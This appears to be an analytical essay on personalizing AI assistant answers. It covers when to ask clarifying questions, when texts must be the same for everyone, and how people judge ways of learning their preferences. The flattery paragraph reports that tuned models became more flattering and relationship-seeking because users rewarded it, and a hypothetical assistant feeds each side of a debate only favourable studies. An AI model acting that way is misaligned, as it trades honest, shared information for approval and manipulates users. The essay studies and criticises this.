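When a request is unclear, whether a model should guess, cover every meaning or ask a question depends on how sure it is of the intended meaning. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and an answer to the right one is worth 5 points while an answer to the wrong one is worth 2. An answer that covers both is worth 4. Asking first leads to the right answer but takes off half a point for the delay, leaving 4.5. If the model's guess is right with probability *p*, guessing is worth 2 + 3*p* on average. Guessing is then better than covering both meanings if *p* is above about 67%, and better than asking if *p* is above about 83%.

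Asking a clarifying question doesn't dominate guessing, even when asking has the higher average score. People who meant the more likely thing would have received a 5 immediately from a guess, but get a 4.5 when the model asks first. Everyone gains from a question only if the model would otherwise have failed everyone, for instance by giving a vague answer.

Questions about a specific request probably help more than questions about general taste. Some participants in Peng and colleagues' study said they liked minimal screens but chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. People may not know which preference matters until they see the options, in which case showing two short drafts could work better than asking.

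### When people need the same answer

Some texts serve their purpose only if everyone gets the same version. A city can't publish a separate speed limit for each driver, and a council that must set a parks budget needs one figure. For these texts the gap is a real loss, but an assistant can't remove it by tailoring the text.

People also need common facts to argue about. An assistant could show supporters of school vouchers only the favourable studies and opponents only the unfavourable ones. Both sides might rate its answers highly, then arrive at a school board meeting with no evidence in common. Giving both sides the same answer can reduce approval only modestly, since the balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' study kept most of the approval that one-sided answers got from the side they favoured.

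Flattery is another reason to distrust a gain in satisfaction. In PRISM-X, the tuned models were more flattering and tried harder to form a relationship with the user than the untuned ones, and participants rewarded both traits. Flattery also grew during conversations, because more flattering replies tended to make users more agreeable, and more agreeable users tended to get more flattering replies. The tuned models included the one trained on pooled ratings, so giving everyone the same model doesn't solve the problem. The problem comes from training on immediate approval, although a model that knows its user could presumably flatter more precisely.

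Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on average preferences serves minorities badly. Gârbacea calls personalization "a genuine Pareto improvement" because people with unusual tastes gain and nobody else loses. Gârbacea accepts that personalization can isolate people among opinions they already hold, keep their values from changing and make manipulation easier, and proposes *bounded personalization*, in which safety rules apply to everyone and the rest can vary.

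Tailoring answers is a Pareto improvement if the system knows each person's taste and nobody minds what others receive. Either condition can fail. The model with a user description in its prompt did worse than the generic one, and some people object to anyone receiving certain answers, as in the example about disciplining a pet. The case for tailoring is strongest for length, layout and technical depth, which cause much of the disagreement between annotators, because an assistant can vary all three and still give everyone the same facts.

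People also care how a system learns their preferences. On average, Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit choices and stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. Someone who has asked for short answers knows the assistant is leaving out detail and can ask for it.
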